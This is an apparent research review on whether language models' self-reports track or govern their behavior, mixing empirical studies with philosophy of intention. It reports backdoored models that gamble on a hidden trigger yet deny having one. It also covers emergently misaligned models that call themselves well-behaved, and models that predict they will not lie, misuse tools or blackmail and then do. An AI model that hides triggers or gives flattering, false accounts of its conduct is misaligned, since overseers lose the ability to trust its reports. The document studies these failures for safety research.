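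Wang and colleagues' paper has much the same gap. Its test scores for the risk task measure self-reports, and it gives the accuracy of the model's choices only for a variant with a hidden trigger. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a forerunner of the paper, provides the missing measurement. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 80% of a set of 288 questions, such as whether to post a meme that will certainly get 100 likes or one that will get either 1,000 or none, and tested it on the rest. The model chose as trained about 97% of the time, whether the adapter covered every layer or only one of the middle layers. A directly trained steering vector did better. A vector averaged from the adapter's additions could also shift both choices and self-reports.

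The earlier study also looked for a separate mechanism behind the self-reports. The researchers added the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn and measured its effect on four sets of ten questions. One set was about the model's own attitude to risk, and another had nearly the same questions without the word "you". The other two required the model to make choices, one in the format of the training data and the other in a new format. The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets, and removing "you" made little difference to the answers. The researchers concluded that there may be no separate "awareness mechanism".

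In the comments on *Mechanisms of Awareness*, a reader objected that the results leave open whether awareness requires "something else", and an author agreed that they were not conclusive. The objection seems right. If a vector first changed how the model represented itself, and that representation then changed its choices, adding the vector early enough would still affect answers to both kinds of question. The result for "you" is more informative because it suggests that the vector makes the model favor risk in general, and that saying "I am risk-seeking" is only one effect of this. Even so, a model may interpret a question about risk as being about itself even if the question doesn't say "you".

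The variant with the hidden trigger shows that the behavior can occur without the report. Wang and colleagues trained models to gamble when a certain text was present and to play safe otherwise. The models did so almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. A commenter on the forerunner suggested that because having a hidden trigger sounds unsafe, training a model to play safe may also have trained it to deny having one. The same training toward safety would then have produced both the cautious choices and the false report. This may be partly right, but Wang and colleagues also tried training the models to behave normally without the trigger, as Betley and colleagues had, and accurate reports still did not appear.

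### Changing the disposition and changing it back

The common cause could be broader than a taste for risk. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in this later training is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant slips security flaws into code, it is more likely to be malicious, and a malicious character would also behave badly elsewhere and might well call itself malicious. On this account, the character causes both the behavior and the self-reports.

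This would explain the results of *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, in which Vaugrante and colleagues made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful and then reversed the training. They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained each on correct versions of the same material. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts ten times and had another model score the worst response to each prompt. They also used four methods to have the models rate themselves, for example as good or evil. In one, the models answered an unrelated question in either of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

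On scales from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the harmful training to 0.43 after the corrective training, and their average self-rating on the main measure fell from 0.62 to 0.14. For the code models, harmfulness fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-ratings from 0.36 to 0.23. Across all 15 models, including the originals, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

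The self-ratings clearly tracked the models' behavior. But the researchers changed the models' disposition and observed the reports, so the experiment cannot show whether the reports have any effect. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the internal representations behind the self-ratings, and that models trained on harmful data may simply learn to describe themselves as harmful.

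The self-ratings also stopped tracking behavior in the two smaller trivia models after corrective training. The training reduced the largest trivia model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages imply that the smaller models' harmfulness fell only from about 0.67 to about 0.55, even though their self-ratings dropped, so anyone relying on those ratings would have thought the training had worked much better than it did. If one factor fully determined both the ratings and the behavior, they should have recovered together. The training must have affected the self-ratings partly through something other than a shared factor.

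Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split in a follow-up study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each resulting model whether a description of a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one fitted it better. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice chose the harmful description in 96% to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time. Yet the security and legal models were among the most harmful of the six. In ten tries per question, the security model gave at least one harmful response to 97% of the test questions, and the legal model to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, from another developer, showed the same split, though less cleanly.

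This does not contradict Bozoukov and colleagues' finding that a model trained on insecure code usually admits that its code is insecure. They asked about the behavior they had trained, while Weckauff and colleagues asked about the model's general character. Training on insecure code apparently changes what a model says about its code more easily than what it says about its character.

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for the two tendencies inside the models. They found one direction in the activations that separated harmful responses from harmless ones and another that separated unfavorable self-ratings from favorable ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all six models, including the three whose self-descriptions matched their behavior. This preliminary analysis suggests that even an accurate self-report need not come from the same direction as the behavior. A common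 cause is still possible, because the training could have changed two separate things at once. But the result makes it less plausible that behavior and self-descriptions rely on a single stored tendency throughout.

Assistant training may also keep a disposition out of the report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) notes that developers train assistants heavily to make claims such as "I am helpful and harmless". Kutsyk and Zieliński see no reason to expect one newly learned direction to overcome that training, so they built an adapter to keep the direction active while the model answers questions about itself. They computed the direction as the average difference between a model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts. They trained the adapter on 37 general questions that did not mention any particular behavior,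 such as whether there was anything unusual about how the model responded.

With the adapter in place, fine-tuned models revealed all seven hidden behaviors that had been trained into them, such as switching to French after a certain marker. Replacing the behavior's direction with a random one produced no accurate reports. This is good evidence that an internal state tied to a behavior can also supply the content of a report about it, and some evidence that the connection may have to be built, although it seems to exist from the start in the risk-trained models.

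### What a common cause leaves open

The common-cause view explains the accuracy of self-reports with machinery that the models need anyway. It covers the successes, and with some additions it covers the failures. What it cannot do is show that there is no further influence running from the self-description to the behavior. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's rate of gambling from 10% to 90% and also leads the model to represent itself as a risk-taker. In the simplest case,

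gambling rate = 10% + *bD* + *cS*,

where *D* is 1 if the model has the trained disposition and *S* is 1 if it represents itself as a risk-taker, and each is otherwise 0. The number *b* is the direct effect of the disposition, and *c* is the effect of the self-representation. Fine-tuning changes *D* and *S* together, so it reveals only that *b* and *c* add up to 80 percentage points. To find out how the 80 points divide, a researcher has to change the self-representation alone. The table shows what she should then see under three of the possible divisions.

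| Structure | *b* | *c* | Risk-trained model that no longer represents itself as a risk-taker | Original model that now represents itself as a risk-taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause only | 80 | 0 | Gambles 90% of the time | Gambles 10% of the time |
| Common cause and steering | 50 | 30 | 60% | 40% |
| Steering only | 0 | 80 | 10% | 90% |

Real effects may not be additive. For instance, a self-representation might matter only when a choice is close, or only when the disposition is weak. But the formula does not affect the basic prediction that changing the self-description alone will change the behavior only if the self-description helps cause it.

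Steering vectors have not settled the matter, even though adding one is an intervention. A vector that changes both the choices and the answers sets *D* and *S* at the same time, just as fine-tuning does. It may or may not affect the choices through the way the model represents itself.

The mismatches between report and behavior are more informative. Wang and colleagues' models gambled when a trigger was present but couldn't report the trigger, and Weckauff and colleagues' legal and security models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as well-behaved. Neither behavior came from an openly stated self-description that matched it. In another of Weckauff and colleagues' experiments, training models to claim consciousness before the harmful fine-tuning made their self-ratings worse but hardly changed how harmful they were. These cases make it unlikely that behavior always depends on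 a matching self-description. They don't rule out a smaller influence, or one that exists only in models whose reports are accurate. A model might also represent itself correctly inside but not say so because of how it was trained to speak.

The common-cause view is simpler, which is a fair argument for it when the training contained only choices between two options. That training didn't reward the model for describing itself, and a common cause can explain the results without an extra causal link from self-image to behavior. The argument is weaker for ordinary assistants, whose developers train them on statements about their own character as well as on conduct. It also depends on the kind of common cause. If the cause is a character in Marks and colleagues' sense, the model may imitate how a person's self-image affects their behavior, and that link would then be part of the character.

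The direct evidence is mixed. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, made a model misaligned by training it on a misaligned model's self-reports, though training on such text may pass on more than the self-description it contains. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* found some steering vectors that changed only reported risk-taking and others that mainly changed choices. Agreement between report and behavior within a single conversation is even harder to interpret. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) explains that it can come from a disposition the model acquired in training or from prompt wording that shifts both the report and the behavior.

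## The view that self-reports describe AI systems in general

A third view holds that many self-reports describe AI systems in general, whereas the self-knowledge and common-cause views both assume that a self-report is about the model that gives it. A language model's training text contains a great deal about how AI assistants behave, and a model that says it would not lie under pressure may be repeating what it learned there. Similarly, a driver could say that she slows down in fog, and probably be right, just by knowing that most drivers do. Such reports can match behavior fairly well in a group of similar models, but if one model began to behave differently from the rest, its report would stay the same.

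### Predicting where a model will misbehave

Blandfort and Pawar tested models on nine evaluations. Some measure knowledge, demographic bias or a tendency to give in to a user who disagrees. Others put the model in a situation where it can lie, misuse a tool, break an airline's booking policy or blackmail someone. The study included six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The larger models each ran once with reasoning and once without, which made twelve entries in total.

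Each evaluation covers several conditions, which in the one on giving in are academic subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on a subject, a user insists that another answer is right, and the researchers measure the share of its correct answers that the model abandons. They also ask the model to predict this rate for every subject, and score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of history questions, 30% of law questions and 50% of physics questions. Predictions of 0%, 20% and 40% would score a perfect 1, even though each is 10 points too low. Predicting 30% for every subject would match the average but score 0. The score therefore shows whether a model can predict where it is more likely to misbehave. The researchers measured errors in the overall level separately.

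The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of +0.04 with their behavior when they had only a description of the situation, and +0.24 when they saw the exact questions. To test whether this increase reflected self-knowledge, the researchers also asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's behavior.

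| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' average answer about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models shown the exact questions did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage is probably small. The last column needs more caution because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. Comparing single models avoids this problem and gave nearly the same result. Answers correlated at +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behavior of other models.

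Models also showed no advantage in predicting themselves when given a record of their own past behavior. Models that saw their measured rates for other conditions reached +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached +0.28. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than smaller models'. The best predictor was the average measured behavior of the other models, which reached +0.53.

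These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was only about 4% for knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. The airline test is therefore one of the best places to look for self-knowledge. It is also one of the hardest, since it had only seven conditions to predict and the models saw just the opening of what could be a long exchange with a customer. A model might know itself quite well and still do badly there.

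The predictions may still contain some information specific to each model. After the researchers controlled for the other models' behavior, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with behavior, mostly because of the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to users. Self-knowledge could explain part of this correlation, but so could a model reading the questions more carefully than its peers do on average.

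### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself does change the level of its answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, predictions about "you" were on average 15 percentage points lower than predictions about AI agents in general. When the models had the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. It was largest, at 32 points, when they had only a description of a test that let them earn more marks by picking an answer they believed was wrong. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, predictions about "you" were 7 points higher, so the models were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

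Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. When the researchers varied the wording, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. A model tends to state a policy of not giving in to users when asked about itself, but estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant, and in one case it predicted 100%. Describing the misconduct explicitly made the denials stronger. One Gemini model's average prediction for the exam test fell from 75% to zero once the question explained that the behavior meant choosing wrong answers for marks.

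A model's statement of policy need not be a forecast of its behavior, but it's a bad sign for the policy if the model doesn't follow it. On the evaluation of tool misuse under pressure, the rates the models predicted for themselves were 42 points below their actual rates.

### Comparing models with one another

Those correlations compare situations within each model. They don't show whether a model that calls itself more cautious than other models really is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with a questionnaire about things AI assistants do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, so their failures might have come from asking models about traits that don't fit them.

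Contreras gave 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each, and found five traits on which the models' answers differed: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these for the same traits, and three language models rated all of them.

Across the five traits, self-reports correlated on average at .09 with the human ratings. The ratings were good enough to reveal a much stronger relationship, since human and AI raters agreed at .51. Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, but with only 25 models, the uncertainty range includes zero. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

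Each model gave much the same answers every time, and those answers reliably distinguished it from the others. If every model had given one general description of AI assistants, they would not have differed this way, so the result is not quite further evidence that self-reports are generic. The self-reports were specific to each model but mostly wrong about it. Contreras suggests that later training gives a model a consistent way of presenting itself without making that presentation match what the model does.

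On responsiveness, self-reports correlated more strongly with the AI raters' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18). A developer who checked self-reports only against an AI rater could therefore consider them accurate when people would not. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = .04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Guessing a setting from one's own text

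A model can also treat its own output as an outsider would, and report on itself from that. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring word with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. That is 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% at 2. Developers can change the setting for every conversation, so a model cannot have learned its current value in training.

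Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a Gemini model that correctly inferred its sampling temperature from its own text. They count this as introspection in a minimal sense, because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. If someone takes a feverish woman's temperature while she sleeps and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report her fever without introspecting.

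Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model given the same request and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

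This is a hard test of self-knowledge because the temperature takes effect only after the model has scored the possible words. A model could in principle detect a high setting from words in its text that it had scored as unlikely, information an outsider lacks. The models seem to have relied instead on general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

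Tests of ordinary behavior reveal more about a model's self-knowledge than tests of a setting it has no direct access to. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected model behaviors, mostly in response to real users' requests, and ran experiments to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters to *a* and *b*, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

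The researchers turned these results into yes-or-no questions. The answer was "yes" if an edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by 15 points or less. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and separately on the same number about Llama. Each model became much better at predicting itself, but the other model predicted it just as well. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as any of them. The training seems to have taught the models a skill that does not depend on which model's behavior they are predicting.

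*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found more mixed results with a wider set of questions. In one comparison, a Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In another, with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. Larger models also mispredicted their own behavior. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem correctly and said that adding a certain misleading statement would not change their answer. When the statement was added, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten.

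### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own tendencies, researchers might teach them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and ran into what they call a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60% of some group of questions, and researchers train it to say "60" when asked for its rate. The training changes weights that the model also uses to answer the questions, and afterwards it answers "yes" to 70% of them. It still reports 60%, which was its rate before the training.

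Measuring the new behavior and training again may not help, because the new training can change the behavior again. The researchers need a fixed point, a record that still describes the model after it has learned the record. Imagine that training the original model to report a rate of *x*% always produces a model whose real rate is

58 + 0.2*x*.

Training the original model on 60 gives 70, training the original on 70 gives 72, and training the original on 72 gives 72.4. The results settle at 72.5, where the report and the behavior agree. Real models need not follow this rule, and if behavior depended strongly enough on the number in the record, the process might never settle.

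Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, measuring how much more readily a model agrees with a statement when agreeing means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This bias differs widely between models. Gemma 4 31B changed very little in training, and its predictions fitted its old and new behavior almost equally well. Qwen2.5 72B changed more, and its predictions correlated at .95 with its old behavior and .85 with its new behavior. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most. The researchers say that it partly describes its former self, but its predictions scored .74 for its old behavior and .93 for its new behavior, so Qwen is the better example of a model doing this.

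The model's behavior changed after it learned a self-description, but this was not self-regulation. A training algorithm changed the weights, and nothing compared the model's behavior with the description. The behavior also moved away from the description, whereas self-regulation would have kept the two close. Training on unrelated material can shift a model's behavior in the same way.

To find out whether the content of the description mattered, the researchers would have had to train copies of one model on different rates, including false ones, and compare the results. In the invented rule, the 0.2 represents the influence of the description's content, and the 58 includes the side effects of training. If the 0.2 were zero, every copy would behave the same way, whatever it had learned to say about itself.

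Other studies suggest that the fixed-point problem is manageable. In *Introspective Coupling*, models learned from explanations of their old behavior. Where their new behavior called for a different explanation, they gave the new one 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the added pressure to keep behaving like the original model, their explanations fitted the old behavior better. Zeng and colleagues found no significant benefit from updating the training answers as the model changed. Karvonen and colleagues kept a model's behavior almost fixed during training, and its predictions did not improve. Outdated training answers therefore can't be the main reason models predict themselves no better than outsiders do.

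### What a model might still know about itself

Defenders of self-knowledge can reply that a rate across many situations is unusually difficult for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that this is because no single computation contains the rate. When a model responds to one prompt, its activations contain information about the response's properties, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. A rate over hundreds of prompts depends on what the weights would do if someone ran them many times, and training can do little more than teach the model to associate a type of question with a number.

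The researchers' training results fit this hypothesis. They trained models to predict properties of single responses, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on types of question left out of the training, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But when the models described their behavior across situations, the correlations changed little, from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen. This resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two studies, because a model can predict its next response well without accurately describing how it generally behaves.

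Dispositions that researchers instill may be another exception. If fine-tuning a model to take risks works like adding a steering vector, the tendency is present even when the model answers questions about itself. A model's tendency to give in to users more often on law than on physics may not be constantly present in this way.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar difference with tools that translate a model's activations into words. In earlier studies, such tools had helped investigators find quirks trained into models, which often show up as content that nothing in the prompt explains. But the tools did not help predict how edits would change natural behavior, which was usually caused by a feature of the prompt. This is another reason not to generalize from specially trained models to ordinary ones.

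The distinction does not settle every disagreement. Plunkett and colleagues improved models' reports about preferences that fine-tuning had not shaped, and those preferences also covered many choices. General knowledge of what assistants prefer could explain some of that accuracy, since nobody had chosen those preferences at random. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations of single decisions, as one would expect from the reply. But Karvonen and colleagues also asked about single prompts and found no advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found one with the same two models and a narrower set of prompts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model facing a wide range of behaviors needs more training before the advantage appears.

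A fixed description of AI assistants also cannot explain why models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training. But the training might have changed their view of AI systems in general. Asking the same models about other assistants would help show whether it did.

Even a generic self-description could affect behavior. A model that has learned that AI assistants refuse certain requests might refuse them for that reason, much as a new employee learns what people in the job are supposed to do. Its self-report would then help produce the behavior without containing any information specific to the model. Any such influence is limited, however, since many models made the flattering prediction that they would not commit misconduct and then committed it.

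## The view that describing oneself can govern what one does

A tennis player who thinks "I'm going to lose this match" may be predicting a loss, or she may have decided to lose on purpose. Hieronymi (2026) observes in *Prediction and Decision* that both leave her with what is in some sense the same view of her future. But a player who has only predicted a loss can keep trying to win, while one who has decided to lose will start missing shots.

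The self-knowledge, common-cause and generic views all treat a model's self-report as something like the forecast, which is correct if it matches the behavior. Several philosophers have argued that people's statements about themselves often work more like the decision. A woman who says "I don't talk about my friends behind their backs" may be committing herself, and the commitment gives her a reason to stop when she is about to gossip. If any of a language model's self-descriptions influence its behavior in this way, the steering structure fits them.

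### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the contrast with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective should correct the word on his list. The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because the mistake was in what he bought. His list has the same relation to his purchases whether it is an order from his wife or an expression of his own intention.

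Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief or a record is supposed to fit the world, whereas someone is supposed to make the world fit an intention or an order. The grammar of a sentence doesn't show whether it expresses a belief or an intention, so Anscombe looks at how the speaker would justify it. Someone who says "I'm going to be late" will usually point to evidence, such as the traffic, while someone who says "I'm going to walk home" will give a reason for walking, such as wanting the exercise. Anscombe counts a statement as an expression of intention if the question "Why?" calls for a reason for acting. A person can also intend one thing and expect another, like a smoker who sincerely says "I'm not going to smoke tonight" but privately expects to.

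Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea". The theory treats the two directions as one relation with its terms reversed, but Frost argues that they are not symmetrical. It also isn't obvious why a wrong forecast is a mistake and a disappointed hope is not, since in both cases the world has failed to match what someone had in mind. Frost keeps Anscombe's contrast but explains it through two kinds of mistake. A mistake in judgment is a belief that falls short of truth or knowledge, and a mistake in performance is an action that fails to achieve what the person was trying to do.

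That version is enough to make sense of the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study, which often predicted no misconduct and then committed it. A model was wrong about itself if its prediction was a forecast, but if the prediction was a statement of policy, the model failed to follow it.

Neither reading settles whether the prediction had any effect. A man who buys the same groceries every week could write a list, leave it in the car and still buy everything on it. The list would express his intention, and buying the wrong item would be his mistake rather than an error in the list, but he would have bought the same things without writing it. A record can also affect what someone does, as it would if the shopper found the detective's list and used it the following week. Direction of fit concerns what ought to change when a description and the behavior disagree. Only an experiment can show whether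 a model would in fact change its conduct, its report or neither.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) draws a related contrast between two ways of answering questions about oneself. In the theoretical stance, a person treats her own beliefs and desires as facts to discover from evidence. In the deliberative stance, she answers by making up her mind. For example, to answer whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky rather than reviewing her past behavior. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* explains that, for Moran, knowledge gained in the deliberative stance is immediate and authoritative and doesn't rest on evidence about oneself.

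One of Moran's examples is a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler knows his history, and from the theoretical stance his resolution is one more psychological fact about him, which may be strong or weak. From the deliberative stance, the resolution is his answer to the question of whether to gamble, and it is up to him whether he stands by it. If he only estimates how strong it is, he is predicting what he will do and no longer resolving to stop. If he ignores his history, he may not think to take a route home that avoids the casino. Moran holds that nobody can intelligibly give up either stance.

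A language model might do something similar when a researcher asks whether it prefers risk or safety, working out whether the gambles are worth taking and reporting the result. When Naphade and colleagues asked a model to predict its verdict on an ethical dilemma, its attention spread more widely over the text, which could be a sign of such reasoning. But if the model makes a matching choice in a separate session, this may show only that the same weights produced the same reasoning twice, in which case the report and the choice have a common cause.

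Many critics think that Moran makes the mind too intellectual. A person can conclude that a spider is harmless and still be afraid of it, so deliberating about an attitude doesn't always determine it. Corbi (2007) objects to Moran's division between the two stances, arguing that much of what Moran describes as their interplay takes place within the deliberative one. On this reading, the gambler has to consider his record when deciding what to do, and he hardly ever regards himself as a psychologist would. Corbi's correction seems right for people, and it would also make the distinction harder to test in a model, because evidence about past behavior could be part of either a forecast or a decision.

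### Living up to what one says

People usually accept what others say about their own thoughts and wishes. McGeer's "agency model", first proposed in 1996, traces the authority of these self-reports to people's capacity to shape their own states of mind, and rejects the explanation that people simply have better information about themselves than others do. Suppose a man tells his sister that he has forgiven her. He may not know his own feelings especially well, but he can make what he said true by no longer bringing up the quarrel and by checking himself when the resentment returns. His sister can also hold him to what he said. McGeer argues that someone without this capacity could not operate as a rational, responsible and self-directed human being. People therefore owe one another some deference about their own minds, as long as they regard one another as responsible.

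In *The Self-Regulating Mind*, McGeer and Pettit (2002) distinguish two ways a system can satisfy constraints on how it represents the world. It may satisfy them simply because of its design, or it may also be able to represent them as constraints and regulate itself to make satisfying them more likely. They argue that the human mind does both. A calculator gives consistent answers because of its circuits, but a bookkeeper who finds that two totals disagree rechecks them because she knows they ought to agree.

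If training has made a model honest, it meets the standard of honesty by design, even if it also describes itself as honest. To regulate itself in McGeer and Pettit's sense, the model would have to treat honesty as a standard, notice when an answer was about to fall short of it, and change the answer for that reason.

The most serious objection is that people confabulate, sincerely giving false explanations of their own behavior. In a series of experiments, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Many people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Anscombe raises a similar doubt about intentions. She describes a man who pumps water into a house, knowing it will poison the people inside, and says he was only doing his job. She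 asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are.

McGeer's account withstands this objection better than a theory based on accuracy would. A woman who invents a reason for preferring a face may then act on that reason, so that her explanation fits her later choices even though it was false when she gave it. But on McGeer's account, a sincere statement is poor evidence until the speaker has acted on it. Weckauff and colleagues' models described themselves as well-behaved but gave harmful answers, and nothing in their results suggests that the descriptions made the answers less harmful.

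On this account, self-regulation also depends on other people. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, writes of the "social infrastructure" of self-knowing agency. In the example of the quarrel, the sister provides some of it by remembering what her brother said. A user can hold a model to its word only within a conversation. The model's closest thing to a lasting relationship is with its developer, who can correct its behavior when it departs from the description, but then the developer is doing the regulating.

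### Predictions that help to fulfill themselves

David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) gives the most explicit mechanism of the four accounts. Velleman describes someone walking up a street who suddenly can't think why he is there. He can see that he is walking, but he stops until he works out why. Velleman concludes that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire is usually strong enough to affect whether they continue.

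This desire would give predictions some power over behavior. A woman who expects to walk home will understand herself if she walks and be puzzled if she finds herself on a bus, so the expectation gives her an additional motive to walk. On Velleman's view, an intention is an expectation of this kind, which a person adopts because she wants to fulfill it, recognizing that it will help bring about the action. She doesn't need evidence in advance, because forming the expectation helps make it true.

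Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman's other motives have a strength of 4 for walking and 5 for taking the bus, and that expecting to do either adds 2. With no expectation, she takes the bus. If she expects to walk, she walks, because 6 is more than 5. But if it's raining and the bus has a strength of 9, she takes the bus despite expecting to walk, so her prediction is wrong. An expectation can therefore be a cause of behavior and still change the choice only when the other motives are close in strength.

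A tennis player who expects to lose is a problem for Velleman's account. Her expectation doesn't seem to give her any motive to lose, and it would be strange if she eased off to understand herself better. Velleman can reply that her expectation isn't an intention, because she didn't adopt it out of a wish to fulfill it. But then, when someone does have an intention, the wish seems to supply much of the motivation that the expectation was supposed to supply. A related worry is that Velleman's theory permits people to believe something because they want it to be true, which is normally a fault in a belief.

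Moran's *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* objects instead that the man in the street already has an immense number of true statements about himself but lacks whatever would let him say what he is doing. On Anscombe's view, this practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", so he could not recover it by observing himself more carefully. *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* accepts much of this but denies that people always know without observation what they are intentionally doing. It argues that Anscombe's claim would suit an infinite agent such as God better than human beings, whose actions can go wrong without their noticing.

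Velleman and Anscombe nevertheless agree that a person's idea of what she is doing can help produce the action. Velleman's version would be easier to test in a language model, since it predicts that changing what an agent expects to do will change what it chooses. For his version to apply, something in the model would have to take the place of the desire for self-understanding. Training on text by people who mostly act consistently with what they say could give a model a similar tendency, whether or not it wants anything.

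### Asking people to predict their behavior

Psychologists have tested whether predictions influence behavior by asking some people for a prediction and leaving others alone. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman. He asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the same group was later asked to do it, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The predicted rate was therefore 45 percentage points above the rate for people who made no prediction, but only 18 points above the predictors' own rate. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing".

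Greenwald and colleagues tried the same thing with students at Ohio State University before the 1984 presidential election. Just before the registration deadline, they telephoned 62 students who were not registered to vote and asked about half of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to register. The evening before the election, they telephoned 60 registered students and asked about half whether they expected to vote. They then checked the county's records.

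| Behavior | Predicted that they would | Did it after making a prediction | Did it without making a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to collect money (Sherman) | 49% | 31% | 4% |
| Registering to vote | 68.8% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Voting | 100% | 86.7% | 61.5% |

The last two columns leave out 16 students who claimed to have registered elsewhere and 4 who claimed to have voted elsewhere. Only the difference in voting was statistically significant, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold under a stricter version of the test, having narrowly met it under the first.

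In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003) repeated the experiment with people more representative of American voters and found no evidence that making a prediction increased turnout. According to Nickerson and Rogers, in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, the replication used the same procedures and a sample nearly ten times as large as the original.

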